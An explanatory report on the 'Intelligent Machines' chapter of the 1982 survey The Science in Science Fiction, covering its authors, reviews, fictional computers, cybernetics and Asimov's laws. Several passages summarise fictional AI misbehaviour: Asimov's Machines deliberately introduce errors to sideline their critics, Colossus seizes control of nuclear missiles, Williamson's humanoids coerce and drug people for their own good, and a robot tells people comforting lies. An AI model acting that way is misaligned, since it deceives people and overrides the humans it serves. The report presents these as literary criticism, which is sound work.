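# Computers and robots in The Science in Science Fiction (1982)

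## The book, its authors and how it judges science fiction

*The Science in Science Fiction*, published in 1982, is an illustrated popular survey that compares the inventions of science fiction with the science of the time. Peter Nicholls, an Australian critic then living in Britain, edited the book and wrote it with two British writers, David Langford and Brian Stableford. Its twelve chapters cover topics ranging from space flight and aliens to time travel, catastrophe and telepathy. The seventh chapter, "Intelligent Machines", is about computers, thinking machines and robots.

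Michael Joseph published the book in London in 1982, as a 208-page hardback and as a paperback under its Mermaid imprint. Alfred A. Knopf published it in New York in 1983, also in both formats, according to Ansible's *Langford Bibliography*, a list on Langford's own website. Author Wars' bibliographic page, *The Science in Science Fiction*, also lists a 1987 reprint by Crescent Books and identifies Roxby Press as the book's packager, a firm that produces books for other publishers to sell.

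The evidence for what the three men wrote is the book's credits and contents list, its reviews, and two of Langford's newsletters from the period. All three men also worked on *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. Its signed entries are separate works, but they show how the men reasoned about the same questions.

### Who wrote what

Nicholls came to the subject from literature. He taught English at university, became the first Administrator of the Science Fiction Foundation in 1971 and edited its journal, *Foundation*, according to his entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. He conceived that encyclopedia in the mid-1970s. The first edition came out in 1979 at about 730,000 words and won a Hugo, the field's best-known award. Stableford, a novelist and critic, was one of its two contributing editors, according to the encyclopedia's entry on its own history.

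Langford worked as a scientist at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston for five years before becoming a full-time writer. His *New and Ongoing* lists two earlier books relevant to this one: *War in 2080* (1979), about the future of military technology, and *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), a collection of mistakes and failed predictions compiled with Chris Morgan.

The project was originally Nicholls's alone. According to Langford (1982), in *Cloud Chamber 10*, a newsletter for fellow fans, Nicholls had taken a job on a weekly magazine series and found that he could not do that and also deliver his manuscript by January 1982, as required by a contract with penalty clauses. Langford and Stableford joined him, each writing about 30,000 words. Langford finished typing on 17 January, so he worked from the science of 1981.

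Only Nicholls's name appeared on the cover, which Langford (1983), in *Cloud Chamber 21*, called a breach of their agreement. The credits inside are more exact, and Author Wars transcribes them. Together with the page numbers in FantLab's *The Science in Science Fiction*, they give this division of labour:

| No. | Chapter | Author | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Journey Into Space | Nicholls | 8–29 |
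| 2 | The Secret is Energy | Nicholls | 30–45 |
| 3 | Aliens | Stableford | 46–65 |
| 4 | The Limits of the Possible | Langford | 66–87 |
| 5 | Time Travel and Other Universes | Nicholls | 88–101 |
| 6 | Holocaust and Catastrophe | Langford | 102–119 |
| 7 | Intelligent Machines | Nicholls and Stableford | 120–135 |
| 8 | Men and Supermen | Stableford | 136–155 |
| 9 | Dreams and Nightmares of the Future | Stableford | 156–167 |
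| 10 | Powers of the Mind | Langford | 168–175 |
| 11 | Mysteries of the Past and the Present | Stableford | 176–189 |
| 12 | Where Science Fiction Gets It Wrong | Langford | 190–201 |

Nicholls and Stableford are credited with the chapter on machines. The credits do not show who wrote which part, so no sentence in it can safely be attributed to either man alone. Langford, who had programmed large computers in FORTRAN at Aldermaston, is not credited for the chapter.

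"Intelligent Machines" is a short chapter for so large a subject. Langford's 30,000 words fill sixty pages, including pictures. At that rate, the chapter's sixteen pages hold about 8,000 words.

A robot is a manufactured mobile machine, and in science fiction it usually looks roughly human. An android is an artificial human being made of organic material. A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", combines a living body with mechanical parts. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things; the mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1947. Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that do things a person would need intelligence to do, and in fiction they are often conscious as well. The book did not always use these terms so strictly. In SFcrowsnest's *The Science In Science Fiction edited by Peter Nichols (book review)* (May 2025), G. F. Willmetts found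 cyborgs called robots on two pages of the chapter.

### Checking stories against science

The authors use much the same method throughout the first eleven chapters. They take an idea from science fiction, explain the relevant science, and say how far the two agree. On travel to the stars, for instance, Willmetts describes a choice between getting close to the speed of light and sending a generation ship, in which the first crew's distant descendants would arrive.

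Langford described making one of these comparisons in his newsletter of January 1982. He wanted to cite *Lucifer's Hammer*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle about an impact from space, as a carefully worked-out disaster story, but then he checked one of its sums. Scientists in the novel put the energy of the impact at 2.7 × 10²⁸ ergs and say that it would boil sixty million cubic kilometres of sea. Langford calculated that it would boil a little over 1,000 cubic kilometres.

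He was right. The impact's energy is 2.7 × 10²¹ joules. Heating a kilogram of sea water to boiling point and turning it into steam takes roughly 2.6 million joules, so the impact could boil about 10¹⁵ kilograms, which is 1,000 cubic kilometres or slightly more. The novelists were out by a factor of nearly 60,000.

That result is a finding about physics and arithmetic, so it would stand whether or not anything ever hit the Earth. It makes no prediction, which is in keeping with the book's introduction. The book's subtitle is "Does Science Fiction Foretell the Future?" According to Willmetts, Nicholls argues in the introduction that science fiction writers cannot predict the future because there is too much diversity, although they occasionally think of an invention before the inventors do. FantLab credits the two-page introduction to all three men. The New York Public Library's catalogue summary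 for *The Science in science fiction* nevertheless refers to the genre's "true and false predictions".

Nicholls and Langford argued the case at greater length in *Prediction*, an entry they both signed in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. They call the idea that science fiction is a literature of prediction the most widespread false belief about it. They say writers nearly always describe what could happen rather than what will. They readily list successes, such as H. G. Wells describing something like the tank in 1903 and more or less the atom bomb in 1914. But they reckon that for every correct prediction there were a dozen that were wrong, or that count as correct only if one stretches the facts. Anyone who publishes enough imagined futures will get some of them right, so a list of successes proves little without a count of the failures.

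Chapter 12, "Where Science Fiction Gets It Wrong", is more about bad science than bad forecasts. Langford uses it for notable cases in which writers depart from what scientists know. Willmetts, describing the last three chapters together, mentions the "fudge factor" that gets a plot moving and gives faster-than-light travel and time travel as examples.

### Possible, buildable, predicted

Asking whether a story "got it right" can mean asking whether the idea is possible in principle, whether anybody can build it, or whether the writer predicted it. The answers differ for Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), in which a giant gun in Florida fires a manned projectile at the Moon. Astronauts have since shown that people can travel to the Moon, but they could not go by Verne's gun, because the acceleration would reduce them to "a thin red smear" on the cabin wall, according to *Scientific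 Errors*, an entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction that Nicholls co-signed. As for prediction, Verne put his gun very close to Cape Canaveral, which Nicholls and Langford rank among his best efforts, though they point out that it was an accident.

"Plausible" here means possible in principle. An idea was plausible in 1982 if it was consistent with the science of that year, even if nobody could yet build it. In practice the line between principle and engineering can be hard to find, and Langford thought other critics drew it carelessly. His example was Arthur C. Clarke's space elevator, a cable reaching from the ground into space. In a later survey of the same field, the university lecturers Robert Lambourne, Michael Shallis and Michael Shortland treated the strength of the cable as a problem that future materials technologists might well overcome.

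In *Close Encounters*, his review of their book, Langford replied that the cable must hold up several thousand miles of its own weight, which may take more strength than the bonds between atoms can theoretically provide. If so, better engineering will not help. He left the question open, wondering, for example, whether anyone could ever make metallic hydrogen stable and tough, but he complained that the lecturers had raised none of this. He also disliked the flat statement that relativity forbids travel back in time, because a lay reader would want to know why. By that standard, a book that judges an idea possible or impossible should also give the reason.

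Science fiction writers were bad at predicting computers. In their joint entry, Nicholls and Langford call the early forecasts "ridiculously askew". Writers were so taken with the dramatic possibilities of the robot that they hardly noticed the computer until it was becoming commonplace. This is a serious failure if one expects science fiction to predict the future, but it has no bearing on whether the kind of robot they imagined is possible, or on whether anyone can make one.

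The book's judgments about scientific principles also seem to have aged better than its judgments about engineering. Willmetts, reading it in 2025, thought the choices for interstellar flight had scarcely changed and only the examples from fiction needed replacing. Another late reader, in LibraryThing's *The Science in Science Fiction*, planned to list everything out of date in a table but gave up a third of the way through because it would have been long and rather petty. This reader found little of the science laughably wrong, but the remarks that researchers hoped for some device within fifty years had dated, and tended to prompt the reply "Yes, I've got one just like it in my kitchen."

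The same reader found just one outright error. The authors called ENIAC, an American machine of 1946, the first working electronic computer, but British codebreakers had used Colossus during the Second World War.

### The reviews, and a complaint about Langford

Reviewers liked the book. David Pringle, in the games magazine *Imagine* in April 1983, called it "an excellent and timely work of non-fiction". He hoped that every would-be science fiction writer would read it and learn that imagination and a way with words are not enough without "a modicum of knowledge". Pringle, like Nicholls, edited *Foundation* at one time, so he had a professional connection to one of the authors. More than forty years later, Willmetts, who mentions no such connection, still thought the book important and better than its successors. He found very few mistakes, mostly about the fiction rather than the science.

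The science fiction author Gene DeWeese reviewed the book for *Science Fiction Review* in 1983. He recommended it to any reader who wonders whether the events in science fiction stories could really happen, and he admired the illustrations and the "clear and interesting prose". But he found Langford condescending and said that Langford did not distinguish authors who made mistakes out of ignorance from those who broke the laws of science on purpose.

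In the newsletter he began the day after finishing his share of the book, Langford discussed a familiar objection to Wells's *The Invisible Man*, that an invisible man would be blind. He wrote that people who raise it imply Wells was too stupid to have thought of it. Wells had in fact thought of it, and left the pigments of the retina faintly visible so that they could still work. Langford was content with this: "any further attention to realism and bang goes the story". He also mentioned that he had just written about invisibility for Nicholls.

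This weakens DeWeese's complaint but does not refute it. DeWeese was describing the printed text, and Langford may have made the point to his friends but left it out of the book, or mentioned it too briefly to be noticed. A title like "Where Science Fiction Gets It Wrong" would not have helped, since readers would take any deliberate liberty discussed under it for a mistake. The charge of condescension is easier to believe. Langford commented on the calculation in *Lucifer's Hammer* that Pournelle had more PhDs than he did, so the novelists must be right.

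DeWeese's distinction also has a problem, because a single scene can fall on both sides of it. In Ansible's *Deep Science*, Langford allows writers "magic science" such as force fields but still asks for common sense. His example is L. Ron Hubbard's *Battlefield Earth*, in which stacked atomic bombs explode one after another inside an impenetrable screen. A reader can accept the screen but not the successive explosions, because the first bomb would have turned the second into plasma.

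DeWeese's complaint does not count against "Intelligent Machines", because it named Langford, who did not write that chapter. Readers would have to judge from what Nicholls and Stableford wrote whether they kept ignorance and licence apart when they dealt with robots and computers. Nicholls had the categories to do so. *Scientific Errors*, which he co-wrote, distinguishes plain mistakes from imaginary science, which a writer invents and tries to make convincing, and from pseudoscience, in which the writer follows a system that most scientists reject.

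## Computers, artificial intelligence and cybernetics

The best evidence of what The Science in Science Fiction says about computers is its description of ENIAC as "the world's first functional electronic computer", which an anonymous LibraryThing reader marked as wrong. The description comes from a segment on computing, so probably from "Intelligent Machines". The reader excuses the mistake because Britain's Colossus was supposedly still secret when the book was written. That excuse looks wrong, because according to New Atlas, the existence of ENIAC's top-secret rivals became public in the 1970s. The description would have been correct if it had called ENIAC the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer.

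The same reader mentions that the book suggested something like an internet connection, but does not name the chapter or any story. This would have been a sensible extrapolation in 1982, because ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, had been running since 1969.

The authors' opinions of particular stories come from other works: Stableford's 1978 doctoral thesis and signed entries in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. The thesis is the safer guide to what Stableford thought in 1982, because the encyclopedia's editors have revised the entries since.

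### Machines the size of buildings

Before electronic computers existed, writers based their thinking machines on robots. A mechanical man needed a mechanical brain small enough to fit inside his head. In Edward Page Mitchell's "The Ablest Man in the World" (1879), a computer inside an idiot's skull turns him into a genius who runs the Russian empire. Yet writers also imagined advanced computers as large as buildings, cities or planets. Stableford and Langford find this contrast odd in *Computers*, their entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

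Franklin (2000) argues in *Computers in Fiction* that fictional computers were colossal because the real ones of the 1940s and 1950s were gigantic. When ENIAC's inventors demonstrated it in February 1946, *Time* described 18,000 tubes and cabinets that filled a room. The machine could calculate a shell's path in less time than the shell took to reach its target. In fiction, a single machine sometimes did the computing for a whole society.

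ENIAC cannot fully explain why science fiction imagined single giant computers. A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Ā*, with its building-sized Games Machine, ran as a magazine serial from August to October 1945, months before the public heard of ENIAC. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), one central machine looks after people all over an underground world. Single machines probably also suited storytelling, because characters can find, argue with or switch off one great machine more easily than a million small ones.

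Most writers failed to foresee the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip and which Intel began selling in 1971. Stableford and Langford's example is *The Outward Urge* (1959), in which John Wyndham has people in 2044 still storing their programs on punched cards. This is physically possible, since punched cards would still work in 2044, but Wyndham assumed that familiar office equipment would stay in use for another 85 years. Punched cards were already going out of use by 1982.

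Howard Fast's "The Martian Shop", from the same year, came closer to predicting how small computers would become. It has a computer that fits into a six-inch cube, but Fast's point is that no foreseeable human technology could make one so small. Only a dozen years later, engineers put a processor on a chip far smaller than his cube.

By the early 1980s people could buy a computer for the home. *The Home Computer Course*, a magazine course of that period archived by World of Spectrum, compared real machines with the standard computer of science fiction. The fictional machine stores every fact and idea anyone has ever had, retrieves any of them instantly, understands every speaker and recognises what it sees. The course called this range of abilities impossible by current standards, but some parts of it were much nearer than others:

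| Ability of the fictional computer | State of the art, according to the course |
|---|---|
| Vast, fast memory | Memories of a thousand million bytes existed |
| Speed | The fastest commercial machines ran well over ten million instructions a second |
| Natural speech | Very close to what films showed |
| Understanding speech | Difficult, because speakers differ so much |
| Recognising objects | In its infancy, though a robot could pick a given item out of a mixed bag |

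Science fiction writers had therefore been too cautious about size, but they had imagined machine perception far beyond what engineers could achieve. A writer in 1950 would probably have expected the opposite, since any child can recognise a spoon but hardly anyone can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head.

### The exception: "A Logic Named Joe"

Murray Leinster's story "A Logic Named Joe" appeared in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding*. Given how long magazines take to produce, he must have written it before ENIAC was unveiled, which may have helped him imagine a computer small enough for the home. In his future every home has at least one "logic", a machine with a screen and a keyboard. People use their logics to look things up, watch programmes, talk to one another and run their charge accounts, and built-in censors keep unsuitable material from children. Franklin describes the logics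 as linked to central supercomputers that hold all knowledge, so Leinster's future still has giant machines alongside the small ones.

The plot begins when one logic, Joe, becomes enterprising and starts helping everybody with everything, including how to commit a perfect murder. Nobody can simply turn the system off, because civilisation has come to depend on it.

Stableford's opinion of this story seems to have changed. In *The Sociology of Science Fiction*, Stableford (1978) listed it among humorous stories about the unintended results of inventions, and said nothing about prediction. He and Langford later signed an encyclopedia entry that describes it as startlingly prophetic "with hindsight". By then, millions of people had acquired computers with a network connection. A survey written in 1982 may therefore not have singled the story out, since even an expert who knew it well could take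 it for a good joke.

Langford, in an undated interview with Richards for the British Computer Society's website, called it "the best lucky guess in the history of science fiction". The encyclopedia's warning about counting hits without misses applies here too, but the luck lay mostly in Leinster's starting assumption of a cheap terminal in every home and a shared store of knowledge. The rest followed by ordinary reasoning, since parents would want a filter and somebody would ask about murder.

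Langford also points out that a popular writer may influence the people who build things, so a story may help bring about what it predicts. For instance, many of NASA's staff grew up reading Robert Heinlein on space suits. This explanation is less convincing for Leinster, because hardly anyone noticed what he had described until it existed.

### Cybernetics and the magic word

Most stories about thinking machines don't explain how the machines think. In his entry *Cybernetics* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Nicholls approaches the question through Wiener's science. Wiener and his colleagues had noticed the same problems in fields that seemed to have little in common, including electrical engineering and the study of nerves. Wiener took the new subject's name from a Greek word for a helmsman, and his 1948 book *Cybernetics* brought the word into general use.

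The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system uses information about its output to correct itself. A helmsman who sees the ship drifting to the left turns the wheel, sees the result and turns it again. A thermostat controls a boiler in the same way. Nicholls's own example is picking up a book from a table, where messages pass between eye and hand and the hand adjusts its path. One can describe each loop without saying whether it is made of brass, wire or nerve.

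Wiener wanted the new science of cybernetics to describe people and machines in neutral terms, because he found that engineers' language made human beings sound like mechanisms and biologists' language made machines sound like people. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, another founder of the subject, compared it to geometry, which studies shapes regardless of which objects have them. In this broad sense, a story about a factory or a government could be a cybernetics story. Nicholls observes that in science fiction "cybernetics" usually means only the creation of artificial intelligence.

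He then complains that surprisingly few stories tackle that problem directly. Far more often the writer conjures up "a magic word from the air". Isaac Asimov said that his robots had positronic brains "and left it at that". Physicists had discovered the positron, the electron's antimatter counterpart, in 1932, so the word sounded modern when Asimov began writing about robots. But it doesn't explain how the brains work, and it makes them less plausible, because positrons and electrons annihilate each other when they meet and ordinary matter is full of electrons.

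The complaint is scientifically fair but weaker as a criticism of Asimov, because his robot stories are about how machines behave under his Laws of Robotics and depend little on how the brains work. He also had no real explanation to use instead, since nobody in 1940 knew how to build a thinking machine, and that was still true in 1982.

In Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966), the characters have to build a machine that could be called conscious, which is harder than building a very complex computer. Nicholls calls the book one of the most comprehensive works of its kind, "if not always comprehensible". He credits Herbert with spelling out some of the steps by which such a machine might conceivably be built, and with facing the questions about free will that it raises. Much of Herbert's vocabulary came from Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). Borrowed terms can also stand in for an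 explanation, but unlike Asimov, who supplies only an adjective, Herbert gives readers a sequence of steps they can dispute.

Other critics have paid more attention to the novel's ending. Stableford grouped it with other novels whose computers have godlike ambitions. Atari Archives' *The computer in science fiction* treats it as the book-length version of an old joke, which Fredric Brown had told in "Answer" (1954). The builders of a great computer ask it whether there is a God, and it replies that there is now. The joke can be so short because it doesn't need to explain how the computer came to think.

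### Heuristics, choice and consciousness

According to Nicholls, real researchers had mainly tried to simulate intelligence through heuristic programming. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that lets a program examine only the promising options. Nicholls mentions chess, where a computer would take billions of years to go through every possible combination.

An example with figures invented for this report shows how much a heuristic shortens a search. Suppose a player has 35 legal moves at each turn. Looking six turns ahead, three for each side, gives 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. Suppose the program instead gives each move a quick score, for captured pieces or control of the centre, and follows up only the best five. That leaves 5⁶, or 15,625, lines. If a machine runs ten million instructions a second and uses a thousand of them on each line, the full search takes about 51 hours and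 the selective one less than two seconds.

A program that examines only the five moves with the best quick scores will miss a winning queen sacrifice if it ranks sixth. A heuristic can find a decent answer in time, but it doesn't guarantee the best one. The name of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, stands for "Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer".

Nicholls says that teaching a machine such short-cuts is the first step towards training it to make choices, which he calls "a vital step towards consciousness". The argument depends on what "choice" means. The chess program chooses by sorting 35 numbers and keeping the top five, and a coin-sorting machine makes roughly the same kind of choice. A person choosing between two jobs is usually also aware of deciding and cares about the result. Nicholls's argument about consciousness needs choice in this fuller sense,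 which heuristic programming does not provide.

Even if "vital" means necessary but not sufficient, a machine that met this one condition could still be as unconscious as a coin sorter. The condition is also doubtful, since a patient who cannot decide or do anything may still be in pain.

The same entry contains a better defence. Nicholls notes that many writers on cybernetics think the human mind is just a complex cybernetic system. If they are right, human choices also consist of small operations that are not individually conscious, and it would be unfair to dismiss the program because its parts are so simple. But this is an argument that some machine could be conscious, and it gives no reason to think that better short-cuts in chess lead to consciousness.

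Stories may also have tied intelligence to consciousness for their own convenience. In a 1982 review of Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980), a study of more than 200 stories and novels, James Tomayko asked whether a device has to be conscious to be truly intelligent, or whether writers add consciousness to make the machine more real to readers who know little about computers. Warrick had reached no conclusion, according to his abstract, which xirdalium's *cybernetic science fiction* reprints. The chess program suggests that a machine can be intelligent without being conscious, at least at narrow tasks.

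By 2026, AI models can handle much broader tasks than the programs of 1982. Programmers train the leading models on huge amounts of data, and the models learn their own short-cuts for narrowing the options instead of relying on hand-written ones. Nicholls's talk of training therefore fits them better than it fitted the earlier programs. Langford told Richards, at about the time of Windows Vista, that strong AI always seemed fairly near but never got closer. His test included understanding colloquial speech and holding a sensible conversation, and current models do both. Their skill at choosing the next word or move has not settled the dispute over whether any of them is conscious.

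### The computer that rules

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), great computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. Small errors appear in their plans. The Machines are making these errors on purpose to ease their opponents out of positions of influence, because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without the Machines. Stableford called the story "quite exceptional" in its enthusiasm for a society run by computers, but he also noticed that the people in it do not really grasp how far the computers have taken over.

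In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a computer also takes power from humans, but without tact. The American government gives the computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer then joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make both governments obey. In their encyclopedia entry, Stableford and Langford place the novel among those about huge computers with "delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up".

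One claim these stories make is that a machine could govern. It would have to gather reliable information about a whole society, predict the effects of its orders and get people to carry them out. Computers of 1982 were nowhere near this. John Brunner saw one of the obstacles in *Stand on Zanzibar*, a novel set in 2010, whose computer Shalmaneser is connected to every television set on Earth. In an exchange reproduced in World of Spectrum's magazine course, Shalmaneser rejects a program because of anomalies in the data on history, commerce, social interaction and culture, all subjects a ruler would need to understand.

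No amount of ability establishes the other claim, that the machine would want to govern. The chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that its programmers wrote a score for it to increase. Running it a million times faster would improve its chess without giving it any desire to govern.

A ruling computer need not lust for power, and Asimov and Jones are closer on this point than they look. Asimov's Machines take control because their builders told them to protect people. In the 1970 film of *Colossus*, the computer justifies its rule by saying that its makers built it to prevent war. Each machine pursues an aim that people gave it, by means they had not expected, with powers they had already handed over. "Delusions of grandeur" is therefore a slightly misleading description of Colossus, because people really had given it control of the missiles.

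Stableford traced the frightening stories to the public mood after Hiroshima rather than treating them as forecasts. He thought that the computer had eventually replaced the atom bomb as science fiction's main symbol of mechanical technology, and that stories in which computers become gods were little more than a caricature of how people already felt about the machines around them. This explains why there are so many such stories, but it cannot show that they are wrong, since an anxious writer may still describe a real danger.

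*The Science in Science Fiction* also describes writers' disagreement over whether people should rebel against computers. Novels by Francis G. Rayer, Philip K. Dick and Ira Levin all include the idea of freeing humanity by smashing the computers, but they differ on whether this is practical or even desirable. Asimov took up the question in "The Life and Times of MULTIVAC", written for *The New York Times* and printed there in January 1975. The hero wins the computer's trust and manages to shut it down. His fellow rebels, who suddenly have to rely on themselves, look less than overjoyed. He asks them whether this isn't what they wanted, and the story ends before anyone replies.

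## Robots, androids and cyborgs

Willmetts found two places where "Intelligent Machines" wrongly labels cyborgs as robots, and these are the most specific evidence of what the chapter contains on robots. They are on pages 131 and 133, close to the end of the chapter, so Nicholls and Stableford probably dealt with computers first. The first label is for Steve Austin, an injured astronaut whom surgeons rebuild with mechanical parts. Page 131 has the cover of *High Crystal*, the third of Martin Caidin's novels about him, printed without its title. The second is for the Cybermen, villains of the television series *Doctor Who*, who have organic brains.

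According to a review on The PorPor Books Blog (2010), the book's illustrations include diagrams, photographs, film and television stills, and artwork from book and magazine covers. Many robots in films and television were human-shaped because filmmakers usually put an actor inside them.

### The human shape and the useful shape

Stableford, Langford and John Clute make the same point about actors in the *Robots* entry of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. They think robots may be the most common science-fiction device in drama because live actors can play them so conveniently. But novelists also gave their robots a human shape, though they could have described any other just as easily.

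Writers give robots human form partly because some plots depend on it. In Asimov's "Evidence" (1946), a politician may secretly be a robot. His opponent cannot tell by watching him, because a robot that followed its built-in rules would behave just like a very good man.

Sympathy is a weaker reason. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an article for computing professionals, Roger Clarke (1993) observed that a robot needs only a few human characteristics for people to treat it as human. Cinema audiences grew fond of R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot that he compared to a rubbish bin.

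Real robots, as Stableford wrote in his 1978 thesis, were "not at all manlike". Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to Asimov's stories, yet his machine, Unimate, was a single heavy arm on a fixed base. It did not need legs, because in a factory the work comes to the machine. Legs would also have added a way to fail, since a two-legged machine has to correct its balance constantly and falls over if the feedback stops. A robot's parts need not even be in one place. Clarke expected many robots to have their main processor somewhere safe, in contact with sensors and limbs at the place of work.

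Anthony Boucher made a practical case for robots shaped to their tasks, which he called "usuform" robots, in two 1943 stories for *Astounding*, "Q.U.R." and "Robinc". Stableford suspected another motive, since Boucher was a Catholic and may have disliked making machines in the image of man. If so, the dislike had faded by 1951, when Boucher published "The Quest for St. Aquin", in which a perfectly logical robot deduces that God exists. Whatever Boucher's motive, a usuform robot would clearly work better for a single repeated job.

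The best argument for giving robots a human shape is that people have built their surroundings to fit their own bodies. A household robot would have to climb stairs, turn door handles, reach shelves and use tools made for a hand with a thumb. A factory owner can rearrange the production line around a machine, but few householders would rebuild a staircase for one. A humanoid robot therefore makes sense as a general servant in a human building, which is the job science fiction usually gives it, but much less sense in a mine or on an assembly line.

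Designers of the period also thought about how people would feel about robots. The introduction to an issue of *Design Quarterly* on robots (Webb, Harkins and Toren, *DQ 121*) suggests that robots will need to look less human as people grow more comfortable with them. On this view, the face and arms are there to reassure the customer, but they could have the opposite effect. According to Stableford, many people once regarded machines in human form as blasphemy.

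### Asimov's laws and the robot that went in circles

Asimov set out his three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", published in March 1942. In slightly shortened form they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

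Asimov credited the Three Laws of Robotics to his editor, John W. Campbell, who put them into words in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought they were implicit in Asimov's earlier stories, according to Langford's entry *Laws of Robotics* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. One of them gives the order casually, and there is danger near the pool. Because Speedy is expensive, the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. The order draws the robot towards the pool and the danger drives it back, so it circles at the distance where the two are equal.

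Suppose the order pulls Speedy forward with a constant force of 4, and the danger pushes it back with a force of 400 divided by its distance from the pool in metres. At 200 metres the push is only 2, so the robot advances. At 50 metres the push is 8, so it retreats. The forces balance at 100 metres on every side of the pool, so Speedy can circle the pool at that distance indefinitely. Doubling the strength of the order would only reduce the circle's radius to 50 metres.

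As the laws are worded, the Second outranks the Third, so Speedy should walk into the danger and fetch the selenium. The deadlock occurs because Asimov treats the laws as competing forces in the robot's brain, where a strong lower law can hold off a weak higher one. One of the men breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which brings in the First Law, and this outweighs the other two.

Clarke compares the situation to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. He suggests that a deadlocked robot should choose one option arbitrarily, or move a short distance in any direction and think again. A small move would save the donkey, since the nearer bale would then attract it more, but it would not help Speedy, because the danger pushes the robot out when it moves inwards and the order pulls it back when it moves outwards. Speedy needs to pick one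 course at random and stick to it, a remedy Asimov gave to some of his later robots.

### What the First Law asks of a machine

Roger Clarke treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments in engineering and asked whether laws like Asimov's could control real machines. His analysis, published eleven years after *The Science in Science Fiction*, shows how heavily the First Law depends on unstated assumptions.

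To obey the First Law, a robot must first be able to recognise a human being, which was beyond machine vision in 1982. Better cameras and software solve only part of the problem, because somebody still has to define "human". Clarke points out that a manufacturer could define it by skin colour, height or accent, and the robot could then injure everybody else without breaking the First Law.

A robot also has to foresee harm and know what counts as harm. In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot realises that unwelcome answers hurt people's feelings, so it tells them whatever they want to hear. It applies the law conscientiously but becomes useless as a source of information. A robot cannot avoid everything that might hurt someone, because nearly every action carries some risk. The robot in "Robbie" knocks the breath out of a girl when it snatches her from the path of a tractor, and a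 machine that refused to cause any harm would have left her there.

Robbie's choice was easy, because being winded is much better than being run over. Suppose instead that a robot can help only one of two people. The first has a 90% chance of a bruise and the second a 1% chance of death. If a death counts as fifty bruises, the expected harm is 0.9 bruises for the first person and 0.5 for the second, so the robot should help the first. If a death counts as a thousand bruises, the second person's expected harm is ten bruises, so the robot should help the second. The First Law doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against bruises, so the programmer has to decide. Clarke found that Asimov's stories were inconsistent about such comparisons. As worded, the law fails even when one terrorist threatens many people, because the robot would break it either by injuring the terrorist or by standing aside.

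Leaving out the troublesome clause about inaction makes matters worse. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), scientists who work near mild radiation find that robots keep rushing in to rescue them, so officials obtain robots that must not injure people but need not protect them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot would not have to catch it.

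Asimov knew about most of these faults, because his plots depended on them. Clarke quotes his "great relief" that he could always find a new angle in the 61 words of the laws. The stories are therefore poor evidence that three short rules could make robots safe, but they are a useful catalogue of how such rules go wrong.

### Rebellion and obedience

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a company mass-produces artificial workers, who eventually rebel and wipe out humanity. The workers are organic, so later writers would call them androids. Jack Williamson used "android" in that sense in the early 1930s, and Edmond Hamilton's Captain Future stories made it standard, according to Stableford. Čapek had little interest in precise engineering. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* interprets the play as a comment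 on slavery, class, race and revolution.

Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes a nearly opposite disaster. His humanoids exist to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take this so literally that they stop people from smoking, drinking and eating unhealthy food. They may drug or lobotomize anyone who remains unhappy.

Asimov's Second Law would have prevented Čapek's rebellion, because it requires robots to obey humans. It would not restrain Williamson's humanoids, and the First Law might even require what they do. Smoking is harmful, so a robot may not let someone smoke, and it must ignore an order to go away because the First Law outranks the Second. The same ranking stops a murderer from using a robot as a weapon. Asimov's robots avoid behaving like the humanoids mainly because he usually gave them a narrower view of harm.

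Williamson's disaster is also more plausible than Čapek's because it requires fewer assumptions. Čapek's workers must come to want freedom, or at least to hate their masters, and a manufacturer would have no reason to build in either feeling. Williamson's humanoids need only be very capable and follow a badly drafted instruction. In the sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), people go to war against them and lose, and one character then defends the machines for protecting humanity from its own abuses. Stableford thought Campbell had probably suggested this twist.

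Asimov said he wrote his robot stories in reaction to a plot he was tired of, in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator". He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". Yet the encyclopedia finds little evidence of it in the robot stories published around 1940, when his own began to appear. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), a man happily marries a robot. Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (1939), whose title Asimov's publisher later reused, is about a robot falsely accused of turning on its creator.

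Stableford had been working on this history for years. He opened a series on science fiction and technology with "The Robot in Science Fiction" in the summer of 1973 (contents list in Cross 2011, *Vector*). The essay drew on his doctoral research, and his thesis places Asimov in "the dominant movement" of his day. Friendly robots were already common before Asimov published one, and murderous robots returned in force in the 1950s. Robots are used to commit a murder in Asimov's own *The Naked Sun* (1956). This chronology also counts against the claim in *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard 2006) that Asimov's formula of the ideal servant almost entirely replaced the murderous robot.

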